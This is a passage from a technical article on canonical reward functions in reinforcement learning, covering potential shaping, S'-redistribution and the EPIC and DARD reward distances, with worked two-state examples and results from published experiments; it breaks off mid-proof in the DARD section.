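# Canonical reward functions: choosing one representative from each class of equivalent rewards

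## Equivalent reward functions and what it means to pick one

A canonical reward function is one reward function that represents a whole class of reward functions with the same consequences for behaviour. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function defines the agent's task by assigning a number to every step the agent might take. Reward functions with very different numbers can define the same task, because an agent would rank its possible courses of action the same way under each of them. A canonicalization is a rule that takes any reward function from such a class and always returns the same member of that class.

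The practical need comes from reward learning. For many real tasks nobody can write down the reward function, so engineers fit one to data, such as expert demonstrations or people's judgements about which of two attempts is better. The usual way to check the learned reward, according to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. This takes a lot of computation, and when the agent does badly it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. A bad reward can also go unnoticed. Suppose a user ranks three states first, second and third, and the learned reward swaps the last two. The agent still goes to the user's first choice, so the error doesn't show. If that state later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the one the user likes least.

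Comparing the learned reward directly with the intended one would catch the swap. But the comparison has to ignore differences that do not matter, so we need to know exactly which differences those are.

### The setting

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a discount γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. The number R(s,a,s') is what the agent receives for moving from state s to state s' by action a. A policy π fixes, for every state, the probability with which the agent takes each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, and the discounted return of the trajectory is

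G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of policy π from state s. Averaging it over the starting states gives the policy's score, J(π). A policy with the highest score is optimal, and ranking all policies by score gives the policy ordering.

The running example is a world with two states, A and B, and γ = 0.5. The agent has two actions, "go to A" and "go to B", which always work. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 1, and every other transition gives 0. The reward function is (0, 1, 0, 0), with the transitions in the order AA, AB, BA, BB. The optimal policy is to switch states at every step. Starting from A, this gives a discounted return of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

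### Potential shaping

Engineers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, but the bonuses can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 at every step and collects 100 at a goal to its right. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 in total and a step back still loses 1, so riding in a loop forever earns more than reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm got a very similar result in 1998 when they rewarded a learning agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalize it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

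The cure is to take back on the return trip whatever the outward trip paid. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each reward the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. To find its effect on a return, add up the shaping terms over the first T steps of a trajectory, each with its discount:

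[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The bonus for entering s₁ cancels against the charge for leaving it one step later, and the same happens at every state in between. Only the two ends remain. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. Every infinite trajectory from s₀ therefore changes its return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does along the way. The agent does not choose where it starts, so the change gives it no reason to act differently. (The bound on Φ matters only when there are infinitely many states, where an unbounded potential can grow fast enough to keep the end term alive.)

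In the two-state world with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2, the shaping terms are (0, 1, −2, −1) and the shaped reward is (0, 2, −2, −1). This reward penalizes every step that begins in B, so it looks like a different task. The four deterministic policies have the following values.

| Policy | From A, under R | From B, under R | From A, shaped | From B, shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never move | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
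| Go to A and stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Go to B and stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Switch every step | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | −4/3 |

Values from A do not change, and values from B all fall by exactly 2. As Klassen notes, this holds for every policy, because the shaped value is V^π(s) − Φ(s). A nearly optimal policy therefore stays just as close to optimal.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping. If every state has the potential c/(γ − 1), the shaping term is (γ − 1) · c/(γ − 1) = c. In the two-state world, adding 1 to every reward corresponds to a potential of −2 in both states and raises each return by 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

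Scaling a reward by a positive number λ multiplies every return by λ, so the ranking doesn't change. (A negative λ would reverse it.) Gleave and colleagues call two bounded rewards equivalent when one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a shaping term with a bounded potential. Rewards that are equivalent in this sense have the same optimal policies for every transition function and starting distribution.

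### Is anything else safe to add?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential shaping, which preserves optimal policies, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, adding any other term to the reward may lead to suboptimal policies. For any such term, there are a reward and a transition function for which no policy is optimal both before and after the term is added.

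"Without further assumptions" is a demanding condition, though, because it means allowing for environments in which any action might lead from any state to any other. Someone designing a reward for a robot on a grid knows that the robot cannot jump across it, and may be unsure only about where the walls are. The 1999 theorem does not settle whether such partial knowledge allows other safe additions.

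Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that for many kinds of partial knowledge about which transitions are possible, bounded potential shaping is still the only addition that preserves the optimal policies in every environment compatible with the designer's knowledge. The result requires only that the set of transitions the designer has not ruled out have "distinguishing actions". This means that whenever the agent might move from s to either of two different states s' and s'', there must be two different actions, one of which can lead to s' and the other to s''.

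The proof constructs the potential. Suppose that adding F never changes the optimal policies in any compatible environment. Every policy is optimal under the reward that is zero everywhere. Adding F to it must leave every policy optimal, so every policy is optimal under F alone. For any two infinite trajectories that begin in the same state, distinguishing actions let us choose a transition function under which the agent can follow either one with certainty. Since all policies are optimal under F, both trajectories must earn the same total of F, so the total depends only on the starting state. Let Φ(s) be minus the total from s. The total from s is F(s,a,s') plus γ times the total from s', so F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is a shaping term.

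So when the environment may vary this much, preserving the optimal policies is equivalent to preserving the whole policy ordering. An F that adds the same amount to every policy's score leaves that ordering unchanged.

### One fixed environment

In a single known environment, changing the reward can preserve the optimal policy but change how the other policies rank. Suppose the agent starts in A or B with equal chance, and the reward for BA rises from 0 to 2, giving (0, 1, 2, 0). Switching every step is still the best policy, but the order of two other policies reverses. Going to B and staying there scores 0.5 under both rewards, while the score for going to A and staying there rises from 0 to 1. Most work on canonical rewards aims to preserve the ordering because, as the three-state example above illustrates, the lower ranks determine what happens when the top choice is no longer available.

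A fixed environment also makes one more change harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced it under the name S'-redistribution. Two rewards differ by S'-redistribution if they have the same expected value over next states for every state and action:

E[R₁(s,a,S')] = E[R₂(s,a,S')], with S' drawn from τ(s,a)

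Suppose an action leads to A or to B with probability one half each. A reward of 3 for landing in A and −1 for landing in B has the same expected value as a reward of 1 in both cases. The agent cannot influence where it lands once it has acted, so its expected return is the same. Transitions that never happen do not affect the expectation, so S'-redistribution can change their rewards arbitrarily.

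Unlike shaping, S'-redistribution depends on the transition function. If the coin lands on A nine times in ten, the two payment schemes pay 2.6 and 1 on average, and swapping one for the other is no longer safe. In the two-state world every action has a single certain outcome, so S'-redistribution can't change the rewards for the four transitions that occur. But R(s,a,s') has eight entries, because it also assigns rewards to four impossible transitions, such as choosing "go to B" in A and landing in A. S'-redistribution can set those four entries to anything, so four numbers are enough to describe the example.

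Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards give the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The result holds for MDPs with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can reach every state.

The reason is that a policy's score is linear in the discounted time it spends on each state–action pair. The score J(π) is the sum, over all pairs, of that time multiplied by the pair's expected reward. Only expected rewards enter the sum, so S'-redistribution has no effect on it. Each policy's times can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Skalse and Abate show that the points for all policies lie in a flat space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions and include a solid region of that space. Two linear functions that rank the points of a solid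 region alike can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The factor corresponds to scaling the reward, and the constant to shaping. The changes to the |S||A| expected rewards that move every policy's score by the same amount form a space of |S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S| dimensions. A potential also has |S| free numbers, one per state, and shaping accounts for all of these changes.

### Why subtracting one reward from another misleads

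As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, the L2 distance between two rewards can be large when they order policies identically and small when they order them in opposite ways. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Multiplying a nonzero reward R by a positive constant c doesn't change how it orders policies, but the distance between R and cR grows without limit as c increases. For positive ε, the rewards εR and −εR order policies in opposite ways (unless all policies tie), yet the distance between them approaches zero as ε does.

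Shaping distorts distances similarly, even without extreme numbers. The distance from (0, 1, 0, 0) to its shaped version (0, 2, −2, −1) is √6, about 2.45. The distance to (0, −1, 0, 0), which penalizes the move the original rewards, is 2, so this measure places the opposite task closer to the original than an equivalent form of the same task.

The distance between two equivalent rewards should be zero, even when their entries differ. Such a distance is called a pseudometric, since an ordinary metric is zero only between a thing and itself. The published reward distances have this property because they canonicalize both rewards before comparing them.

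### Slices, and one point from each

We can treat a reward function as a point in a space with |S||A||S| axes, one per transition. Adding two shaping terms or multiplying one by a constant gives another shaping term, because the potentials add and scale in the same way. The shaping terms therefore form a linear subspace, a flat sheet through the origin. The changes that S'-redistribution allows form another subspace, and the two together span a larger one. Adding each element of this larger subspace to a reward R in turn gives a parallel copy of the subspace that passes through R. Ignoring scale, each class of equivalent rewards is one such copy. Different copies never meet, and together they fill the space.

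In the two-state world, potentials Φ(A) = a and Φ(B) = b give the shaping terms (−a/2, b/2 − a, a/2 − b, −b/2), which trace out a plane in four dimensions. Two numbers tell the parallel planes apart. Writing AA for the reward of the transition AA and so on, they are

u = AB + BB − 2·AA

v = BA + AA − 2·BB

Starting from A, the agent earns u more by going to B and staying than by never leaving A. Starting from B, it earns v more by going to A and staying than by never leaving B. Shaping changes all returns from the same starting state by the same amount, so it cannot change u or v. Both (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, −2, −1) have u = 1 and v = 0. The reward (0, 1, 2, 0), which orders policies differently, has u = 1 and v = 2. Scaling by λ multiplies u and v by λ, so it moves a reward from one slice to another along a ray from the origin.

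A canonicalization picks one point on every slice. Jenner and colleagues compare it to gauge fixing in physics, which means choosing one of many descriptions that predict the same motion. In the two-state world, a simple rule is to shape the reward so that staying in either state has zero reward. This requires the potentials Φ(A) = 2·AA and Φ(B) = 2·BB, and the result always has the form (0, u, v, 0). The original reward (0, 1, 0, 0) is already in this form. The shaped reward needs Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2, which add (0, −1, 2, 1) and return it to (0, 1, 0, 0).

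A rule for choosing a canonical reward should at least give equivalent rewards the same output. A rule that sends every reward to zero would do this, so the output should also be equivalent to the input. Then one can train an agent on the canonical reward, or read it, and still be dealing with the original task. This second requirement implies that inequivalent rewards get different outputs, because two rewards that share an output are both equivalent to it and hence to each other. Together, the two requirements imply that applying the rule twice gives the same result as applying it once. Skalse and colleagues criticize DARD, a canonical form that takes account of which next states are likely, because its output is not always equivalent to its input and may change again on a second application.

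Their own definition includes both shaping and S'-redistribution in the class. It also requires linearity, meaning that the canonical form of a sum is the sum of the canonical forms, and likewise for multiples. Skalse (2025), in *STARC*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, says that linearity is there to simplify the analysis, has little downside in practice, and could probably be removed with some effort. It does exclude some otherwise valid rules. For example, suppose we apply the rule that sets the reward for staying put to zero, then add 1 to every entry. This new rule still gives one output per class, inside the class and unchanged by a second application, but it sends the zero reward to (1, 1, 1, 1) and so is not linear. With a linear rule, the harmless changes are exactly those whose canonical form is zero, and the difference between two canonical rewards is the canonical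 form of their difference.

A linear canonicalization maps 2R to twice the canonical form of R, so it cannot give both rewards the same representative. Removing differences in scale takes a separate step, such as dividing the canonical reward by its norm.

These demands also don't determine which point to pick. We could instead shape the two-state reward so that moving in either direction gives zero reward. This rule is also linear and meets every other demand. It turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (−2/3, 0, 0, −1/3), which penalizes the agent for staying in place.

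## EPIC: removing shaping by averaging over states and actions

Requiring zero reward for staying put, or zero reward for moving, makes the canonical form depend on a few hand-picked transitions. This is fragile in a large problem because a learned reward may be badly wrong on those transitions, and canonicalization would then spread the error to all the others. Gleave and colleagues instead average over states and actions. Computing their canonical form is the first step of Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures the distance between reward functions without training an agent.

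### The formula

The canonical form is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

Here S and S' are states drawn independently from a distribution D_S, and A is an action drawn from a distribution D_A. Whoever compares the rewards chooses both distributions, and neither has to match how the environment behaves.

The formula is easier to follow with a name for the average reward out of a state. Let m(s) = E[R(s,A,S')], the mean reward for leaving s by a random action towards a random state, and let m̄ be the mean of m(S) over D_S. Then

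C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄

Suppose shaping raises the potential of one state x by 1. The reward for every transition out of x falls by 1, which lowers m(x) by 1, so subtracting m(x) restores the 1. The reward for every transition into x rises by γ, and adding γm(x) removes that γ. Shaping also adds a small constant to m at every state, because S' can be x. The last term, −γm̄, removes the effect of this constant. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the operation uses only evaluations of R, so it doesn't require knowing which potential was added, or whether one was.

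### Why shaping cancels

The rule is linear in R, so it is enough to show that it sends every pure shaping term F to zero. The four parts of the formula, applied to F, are

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

γE[F(s',A,S')] = γ²E[Φ(S')] − γΦ(s')

−E[F(s,A,S')] = −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s)

−γE[F(S,A,S')] = −γ²E[Φ(S')] + γE[Φ(S)]

The terms that depend on s or s' cancel, as do the γ² terms, which leaves γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')]. This difference is zero for every potential only if S and S' have the same distribution. The proof by Gleave and colleagues uses that assumption only here.

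Breaking the assumption does limited harm as long as S' is independent of the state the agent leaves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives the same leftover, which is equal for all transitions. Two equivalent rewards would then get canonical forms that differ by a constant. This is a failure of canonicalization, but the correlation that EPIC computes afterwards ignores constants. The harm is greater if S' depends on the state the agent leaves, because E[Φ(S')] then differs between the lines above and the leftover varies between transitions.

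### Which reward the rule picks

For every state s, EPIC's canonical reward C(R)(s,A,S') has mean zero over a random action A and a random next state S'. The first term averages to m(s) and the second to γm̄, and the other two terms subtract these averages.

No other reward in the same shaping class has this property. If two rewards had it, their difference would be a shaping term with mean zero out of every state, so γE[Φ(S')] = Φ(s) for all s. The left side doesn't depend on s, so Φ is a constant c with γc = c. If γ is below 1, then c = 0 and the two rewards are the same.

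An agent that picks actions at random from D_A and then teleports to a random state from D_S has value m(s) + γm̄/(1 − γ) in state s. Using this value function as the potential gives exactly the shaping that EPIC adds. The canonical reward therefore measures how much better or worse a transition is than this agent would expect from s.

Applying the formula to the two-state world requires reward values for transitions that never happen, such as choosing "go to B" in state A and landing in A, because the average over actions and next states includes them. We assume the reward depends only on the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. The action then makes no difference, so D_A drops out of the formula, and four numbers still describe the reward.

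With D_S uniform and γ = 0.5, the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) has means m(A) = 0.5, m(B) = 0 and m̄ = 0.25. Its canonical reward for AB is 1 + 0.5·0 − 0.5 − 0.5·0.25 = 0.375. The shaped version (0, 2, −2, −1) has means m(A) = 1, m(B) = −1.5 and m̄ = −0.25, so its canonical reward for AB is 2 − 0.75 − 1 + 0.125 = 0.375, the same value. The other entries also agree.

| Reward | AA | AB | BA | BB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
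| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Canonical form of both, D_S = (0.5, 0.5) | −0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Canonical form of both, D_S = (0.9, 0.1) | −0.095 | 0.855 | 0.005 | −0.045 |

The canonical reward for going from B to A is 0.125, while the original reward is 0. Being in A is valuable because the agent can earn the reward of 1 from there, and the canonical reward includes part of that value in the reward for moving to A.

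### How much the distributions matter

The last row of the table shows that the canonical representative depends on D_S. Both rows are correct because each rule gives equivalent rewards the same output, and neither distribution has special status. D_A matters in the same way when rewards depend on the action. If pressing a button in state A gives a reward of 1 and all other rewards are 0, m(A) is the probability that D_A assigns to pressing it, and the rule adds γ times that probability to the reward for every transition into A.

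This dependence carries over to distances. EPIC's second step computes the Pearson distance between two canonical rewards, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation over a coverage distribution D of transitions. The distance is also insensitive to the scale of the rewards. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC's distance between two rewards depends on D_S and the coverage distribution. For example, the reward (0, 1, 0, 0) gives 1 for going from A to B, and (0, 0, 1, 0) gives 1 for going back. When both distributions are uniform, the second reward has the canonical form (−0.125, 0.125, 0.375, −0.375), the correlation is 0.6, and the distance is √0.2 ≈ 0.45. If D_S instead puts probability 0.9 on A, and the coverage distribution draws both states of each transition from D_S, the second canonical form becomes (−0.045, 0.405, 0.055,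 −0.495), the correlation rises to 0.93, and the distance falls to 0.18. Changing only one of the two distributions gives a correlation and a distance between these values.

| | Uniform coverage | Coverage concentrated on A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D_S = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| D_S = (0.9, 0.1) | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The skewed distributions bring the rewards closer together because both canonical forms are now mostly a bonus for leaving A. The first reward function rewards that move directly, while the second rewards the return trip, which makes reaching B valuable. The transition AB accounts for 90% of the variance of the first canonical reward and 77% of the second. The two rewards have the same optimal policy, which is to switch at every step, but they rank "go to A and stay" and "go to B and stay" in opposite orders. Whether 0.45 or 0.18 better describes this disagreement depends on which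 transitions one considers important.

Gleave and colleagues offer one reason to prefer broad distributions. Suppose the reward of a single transition, from x to x' by action u, is off by λ > 0. They show in their Proposition 4.3 that the shaping EPIC adds then changes by as much as

λ(1 + γD_S(x)) · D_A(u) · D_S(x')

An error in the reward for one transition (x, u, x') changes m(x) by D_A(u)·D_S(x') times the error, and changes m̄ by D_S(x) times the change in m(x). With 100 states, ten actions and uniform distributions, an error of 1 changes the shaping by about 0.001. In the two-state world, where the action factor drops out, an error of 1 in the reward for staying in A changes the shaping by up to 0.625 under uniform D_S. Under D_S = (0.9, 0.1), it changes the shaping by up to 1.305, which is more than the original error. Spreading D_S and D_A over many states and actions limits the influence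 of any one transition.

If neither D_S nor D gives a state any probability, its rewards have no effect on the distance. But if a distribution covers all pairs of states, the average includes transitions that cannot happen, and nothing in training makes a learned reward accurate on those. Gleave and colleagues accept this because an impossible transition may become possible in a different environment. The canonical form in the next section addresses the problem directly.

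### Computing it

When there are many states or the states are continuous, the averages can't be computed exactly, so the published procedure estimates them from samples. It draws one batch of transitions from the coverage distribution and a second batch of states and actions from D_S and D_A. For each transition in the first batch, it estimates m(s) and m(s') by averaging over the second. It drops m̄ because adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. The number of reward evaluations grows with the product of the two batch sizes.

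Computing EPIC takes much less time than training an agent. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons on PointMass, a task where the agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. With 4,096 samples in each batch, EPIC took 17 seconds, and its 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. Training agents on the rewards would have taken over four hours, even with only three runs per reward.

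### Two ways to do without a canonical form

The same researchers built two simpler distances as baselines.

Episode Return Correlation (ERC) correlates the total returns of whole episodes rather than individual rewards. Shaping changes the return of an infinite episode only by −Φ(s₀), but if episodes start in different states, this change differs between episodes and distorts the correlation. In the two-state world, with one endless episode for each of the four deterministic policies from each starting state, the ERC distance between (0, 1, 0, 0) and its shaped version (0, 2, −2, −1) is 0.38, although the two are equivalent. If two unrelated rewards are given the same shaping, with a huge potential in one starting state, the returns depend almost entirely on where each episode began, so the correlation approaches 1 and the distance approaches 0. With opposite potentials, the distance approaches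 1.

In PointMass, which has random starting states, ERC gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC's estimate was below 0.001. ERC has an advantage when all the rewards are shaped alike. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any running reward and any backflip reward, while ERC gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel.

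The other baseline, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), finds the distance from the second reward to the closest reward equivalent to the first. It varies only the first reward because scaling can bring members of every class arbitrarily close to zero, so if both rewards varied, the smallest distance between any two classes would be zero. NPEC then divides the result by the distance from the zero reward's class to the second reward. The final value can depend on which reward comes first, so NPEC is not a pseudometric.

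NPEC's practical weakness is that it has to search for a potential. Outside small tabular problems, the potential is a neural network fitted by gradient descent, which may stop short of the minimum. The numerator and denominator are then both overestimates, so their ratio can be too high or too low. On PointMass, NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 for the equivalent pair and took over eight hours to compute the 25 comparisons. In other experiments it returned distances above 2, although the true distance cannot exceed 1. EPIC doesn't need a search because it computes its averages with a fixed formula.

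### Tests with known answers

Gleave and colleagues first checked EPIC on 3×3 grids, with uniform D_S and D_A. One of their rewards, Dense, is a rescaled and shaped version of another, Sparse, so the EPIC distance between them is 0, even though they look unrelated when drawn on the grid.

Another pair, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy when every move works as intended, so watching a trained agent in that world would suggest that they describe the same task. But Cliff has a penalty of 4 next to the direct route. If the agent sometimes slips, its best policy under Cliff is a detour along the top row, where it incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, computed without simulating any slipping. The distance reflects this difference because the canonical rewards contain the penalty for falling, whether or not a good agent ever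 falls.

The larger test used PointMaze, in which a simulated point must get around a wall to a goal. The researchers learned rewards in four ways: by regression on the true reward's values, from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, and by two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two. D_S and D_A came from the same transitions, so the state and action distributions changed along with the transition distribution. They then trained new agents on each learned reward and scored them by the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

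| Reward | EPIC × 1000, random | EPIC × 1000, expert | EPIC × 1000, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
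| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances predict the outcome well for the four learned rewards. The two close to the true reward produce good agents in both mazes, and the other two, which are far from it, produce bad ones. The four rewards are in the same order in all three EPIC columns. By EPIC distance, the state-only AIRL reward is 8 times as far from the true reward as the comparison-based one under random coverage, and 5 times as far under expert coverage. For the same pair, the ratio falls from 96 to 2 with NPEC and from 22 to 1.5 with ERC.

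The AIRL rows also show that the usual check, judging a reward by the policy trained alongside it, can miss a bad reward. The policies AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, so the rewards would have passed. But agents trained from scratch on the same rewards visited other transitions and failed.

The researchers designed the Mirage reward to fool all three distances. It equals the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The spot is far from the agent, on the opposite side of the wall, and well away from the best path to the goal. An expert has no reason to go there, so under expert coverage Mirage measures as close to the true reward as the true reward does to itself. A random policy gets there so rarely that the distance estimate of 17.0 has a confidence interval from 3.5 to 35.2. Judged by random-policy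 coverage alone, Mirage would be the best of the five imperfect rewards. Only the mixture, which gets around the wall and then wanders, reveals the problem, with a distance of 397.

No canonicalization could have prevented this, because neither samples nor a trained agent's behavior can reveal faulty transitions that they never include. Odder choices of coverage caused further errors. With a random policy confined to a small square that excluded the goal, the regression reward, previously one of the closest, scored 705, behind the comparison-based reward and one of the AIRL rewards, and Mirage scored 0.03. Sampling states and next states independently kept the learned rewards in order but also failed to detect the problem with Mirage, which scored 0.06.

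### EPIC as a training objective

A differentiable distance can also serve as a loss. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, believed they were the first to use EPIC as a loss. Their robot first practises without a task and learns a continuous range of skills, each with its own internally generated reward. Given a new task, the method searches for the skill whose reward is closest in EPIC distance to the task's reward. This search samples states uniformly within the robot's workspace and needs no trials in the environment.

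On a simulated pushing task, the skill it chose scored 80 before any further training, against 75 for the best method that tried skills out. On a reaching task it scored 96, against 97 for a grid search with trials. The approach requires a task reward that one can evaluate anywhere, which is often unavailable. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) instead adds a term based on the distance to the loss of a reward learner that handles several objectives at once.

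*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) uses EPIC distance to train a reward model that takes camera footage of a robot as input. People or scripts label each moment of a demonstration with the subtask in progress, and the subtask's number serves as the reference reward. The loss adds together the EPIC distance to that reference, a term that makes the reward rise during a demonstration, and a term that trains the model to recognize the current subtask.

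In a real furniture assembly task, a robot that practised for 150 episodes with this reward raised its average number of completed subtasks from 1.10 to 2.45. With two competing learned rewards, it reached 1.25 and 1.10. On unseen demonstrations of four simulated tasks, the reward's EPIC distance from the hand-written one was between 0.47 and 0.54, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for the best competitor on each task. The reward's own distances still correspond to correlations of only 0.42 to 0.56. Its distance for the furniture task was 0.07, but the reference there was the subtask labelling that the model was trained to match.

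Replacing the EPIC loss with ordinary regression on the subtask numbers made the trained agents worse. It would be natural to credit the removal of shaping, but this reward depends only on what the robot sees after each step, and for such rewards EPIC has no shaping to remove. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, give the short proof. If R depends only on s', then m(s) is the same number μ for every state, and

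C(R)(s') = R(s') + γμ − μ − γμ = R(s') − μ

The canonical form only subtracts the mean, so the EPIC distance is the plain Pearson distance between the two rewards. The EPIC loss's advantage over regression was therefore that it did not require matching the scale and offset of the subtask numbers.

### EPIC as a yardstick in recent work

Some recent papers that report EPIC distances make the same simplification. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates predictions of how far a text-based agent has progressed towards its goal, on 2,454 trajectories from five environments. It applies the correlation formula directly to each trajectory and averages the results. A reward model trained on household tasks had a distance of 0.21 on those tasks and between 0.41 and 0.62 on the other four environments, a clear sign of poor transfer. But computing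 the correlation separately for each trajectory also allows the offset and scale of the predictions to differ between trajectories without penalty, so a predictor could rate every moment of a failed attempt above every moment of a successful one.

Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, use EPIC to evaluate the rewards a vision-language model gives when it compares a camera image with a written goal. They fine-tune the model, without using the true reward, to respect simple facts about the task, such as that a pole leaning left is as bad as one leaning right. Fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance to the true reward on all four tasks, from 0.43 to 0.28 on balancing a pole and from 0.34 to 0.31 on reaching with a robot arm. Agents also learned faster with the fine-tuned model's rewards.

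A reward can be far from the true reward and still teach valid behaviour. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate reward for each style of behaviour in the demonstrations. In a task where a two-jointed arm must touch a target, each style's reward penalizes the other ways of bending the arm, while the true reward depends only on the fingertip. Each learned reward is therefore far from the true one, even though it describes a valid way to do the task. Taking the highest of the learned rewards at each point lowered the distance.

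The least favourable evidence comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies systems where a language model writes a reward function as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. The study measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward, for four such systems on 14 robot control tasks. All four systems did far better than chance, with distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 on the ten manipulation tasks, against 0.65 for random rewards. But five rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer. On the manipulation tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in 10. The distance also did not predict how well the agents did. Its rank correlation with benchmark score was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on the others.

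Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the apparent contradiction with the PointMaze results. The PointMaze rewards ranged from nearly perfect to useless, and a distance only had to distinguish between these. The rewards written by language models were mostly decent, and among decent rewards the agent's score may depend more on how easy a reward is to learn from, which EPIC is designed not to measure. The later study also drew its transitions from a competent policy, and Mirage looked perfect under that kind of coverage.

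## DARD: averaging only over likely next states

EPIC's averages include transitions that cannot happen, and a learned reward may be badly wrong on these. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Blake Wulfe and colleagues, gives the example of a transition in which a home robot teleports across a room. The training data contain nothing like this, so the learned reward for it is likely to be arbitrarily wrong.

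Impossible transitions can easily outnumber the possible ones. Suppose an agent moves along a line of 100 cells, one cell left or right at each step. Only 198 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of cells are one step apart, so with uniform D_S, 98% of the pairs in EPIC's averages are impossible transitions, and the average jump is 33 cells. Gleave and colleagues warn that a very broad coverage distribution wastes probability on "impossible transitions like teleporting". But the canonicalization step draws its two states independently, whatever the coverage distribution.

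Their PointMaze results were good despite this, probably because the true reward there ignores the next state. Wulfe and colleagues point out that rewards learned from it tend to ignore the next state too. Such a reward gives a teleport the same value as an ordinary step from the same state, so the impossible transitions do little harm.

### The formula

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) replaces EPIC's random next states with likely ones. It needs a transition model τ, which may be a simulator or a neural network fitted to data. Its transformation is

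C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')]

Here S' is the state reached from s by a random action, and S'' is the state reached from s' by a separate random action. The actions come from D_A, which Wulfe and colleagues spread densely over the possible actions because an agent in training may try almost any of them. In the last term, A is the action that led from s' to S''. As in EPIC, the second step is to compute the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions.

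The proof that shaping cancels again applies the formula to a pure shaping term F:

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
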